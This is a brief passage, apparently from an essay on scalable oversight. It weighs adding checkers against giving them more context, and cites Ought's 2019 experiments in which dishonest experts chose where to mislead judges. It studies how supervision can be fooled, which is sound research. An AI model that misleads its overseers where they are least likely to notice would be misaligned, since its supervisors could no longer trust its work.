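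Adding checkers helps only if some of them read the phrase differently. Giving them more context might help more, but each checker would then have to read more of the work that was supposed to be too large for one person. The dishonest experts in Ought's 2019 experiments could also choose where to mislead, so those experiments are a closer test of supervision than the Towers of Hanoi, even though their judges were people and their trees often failed to finish.
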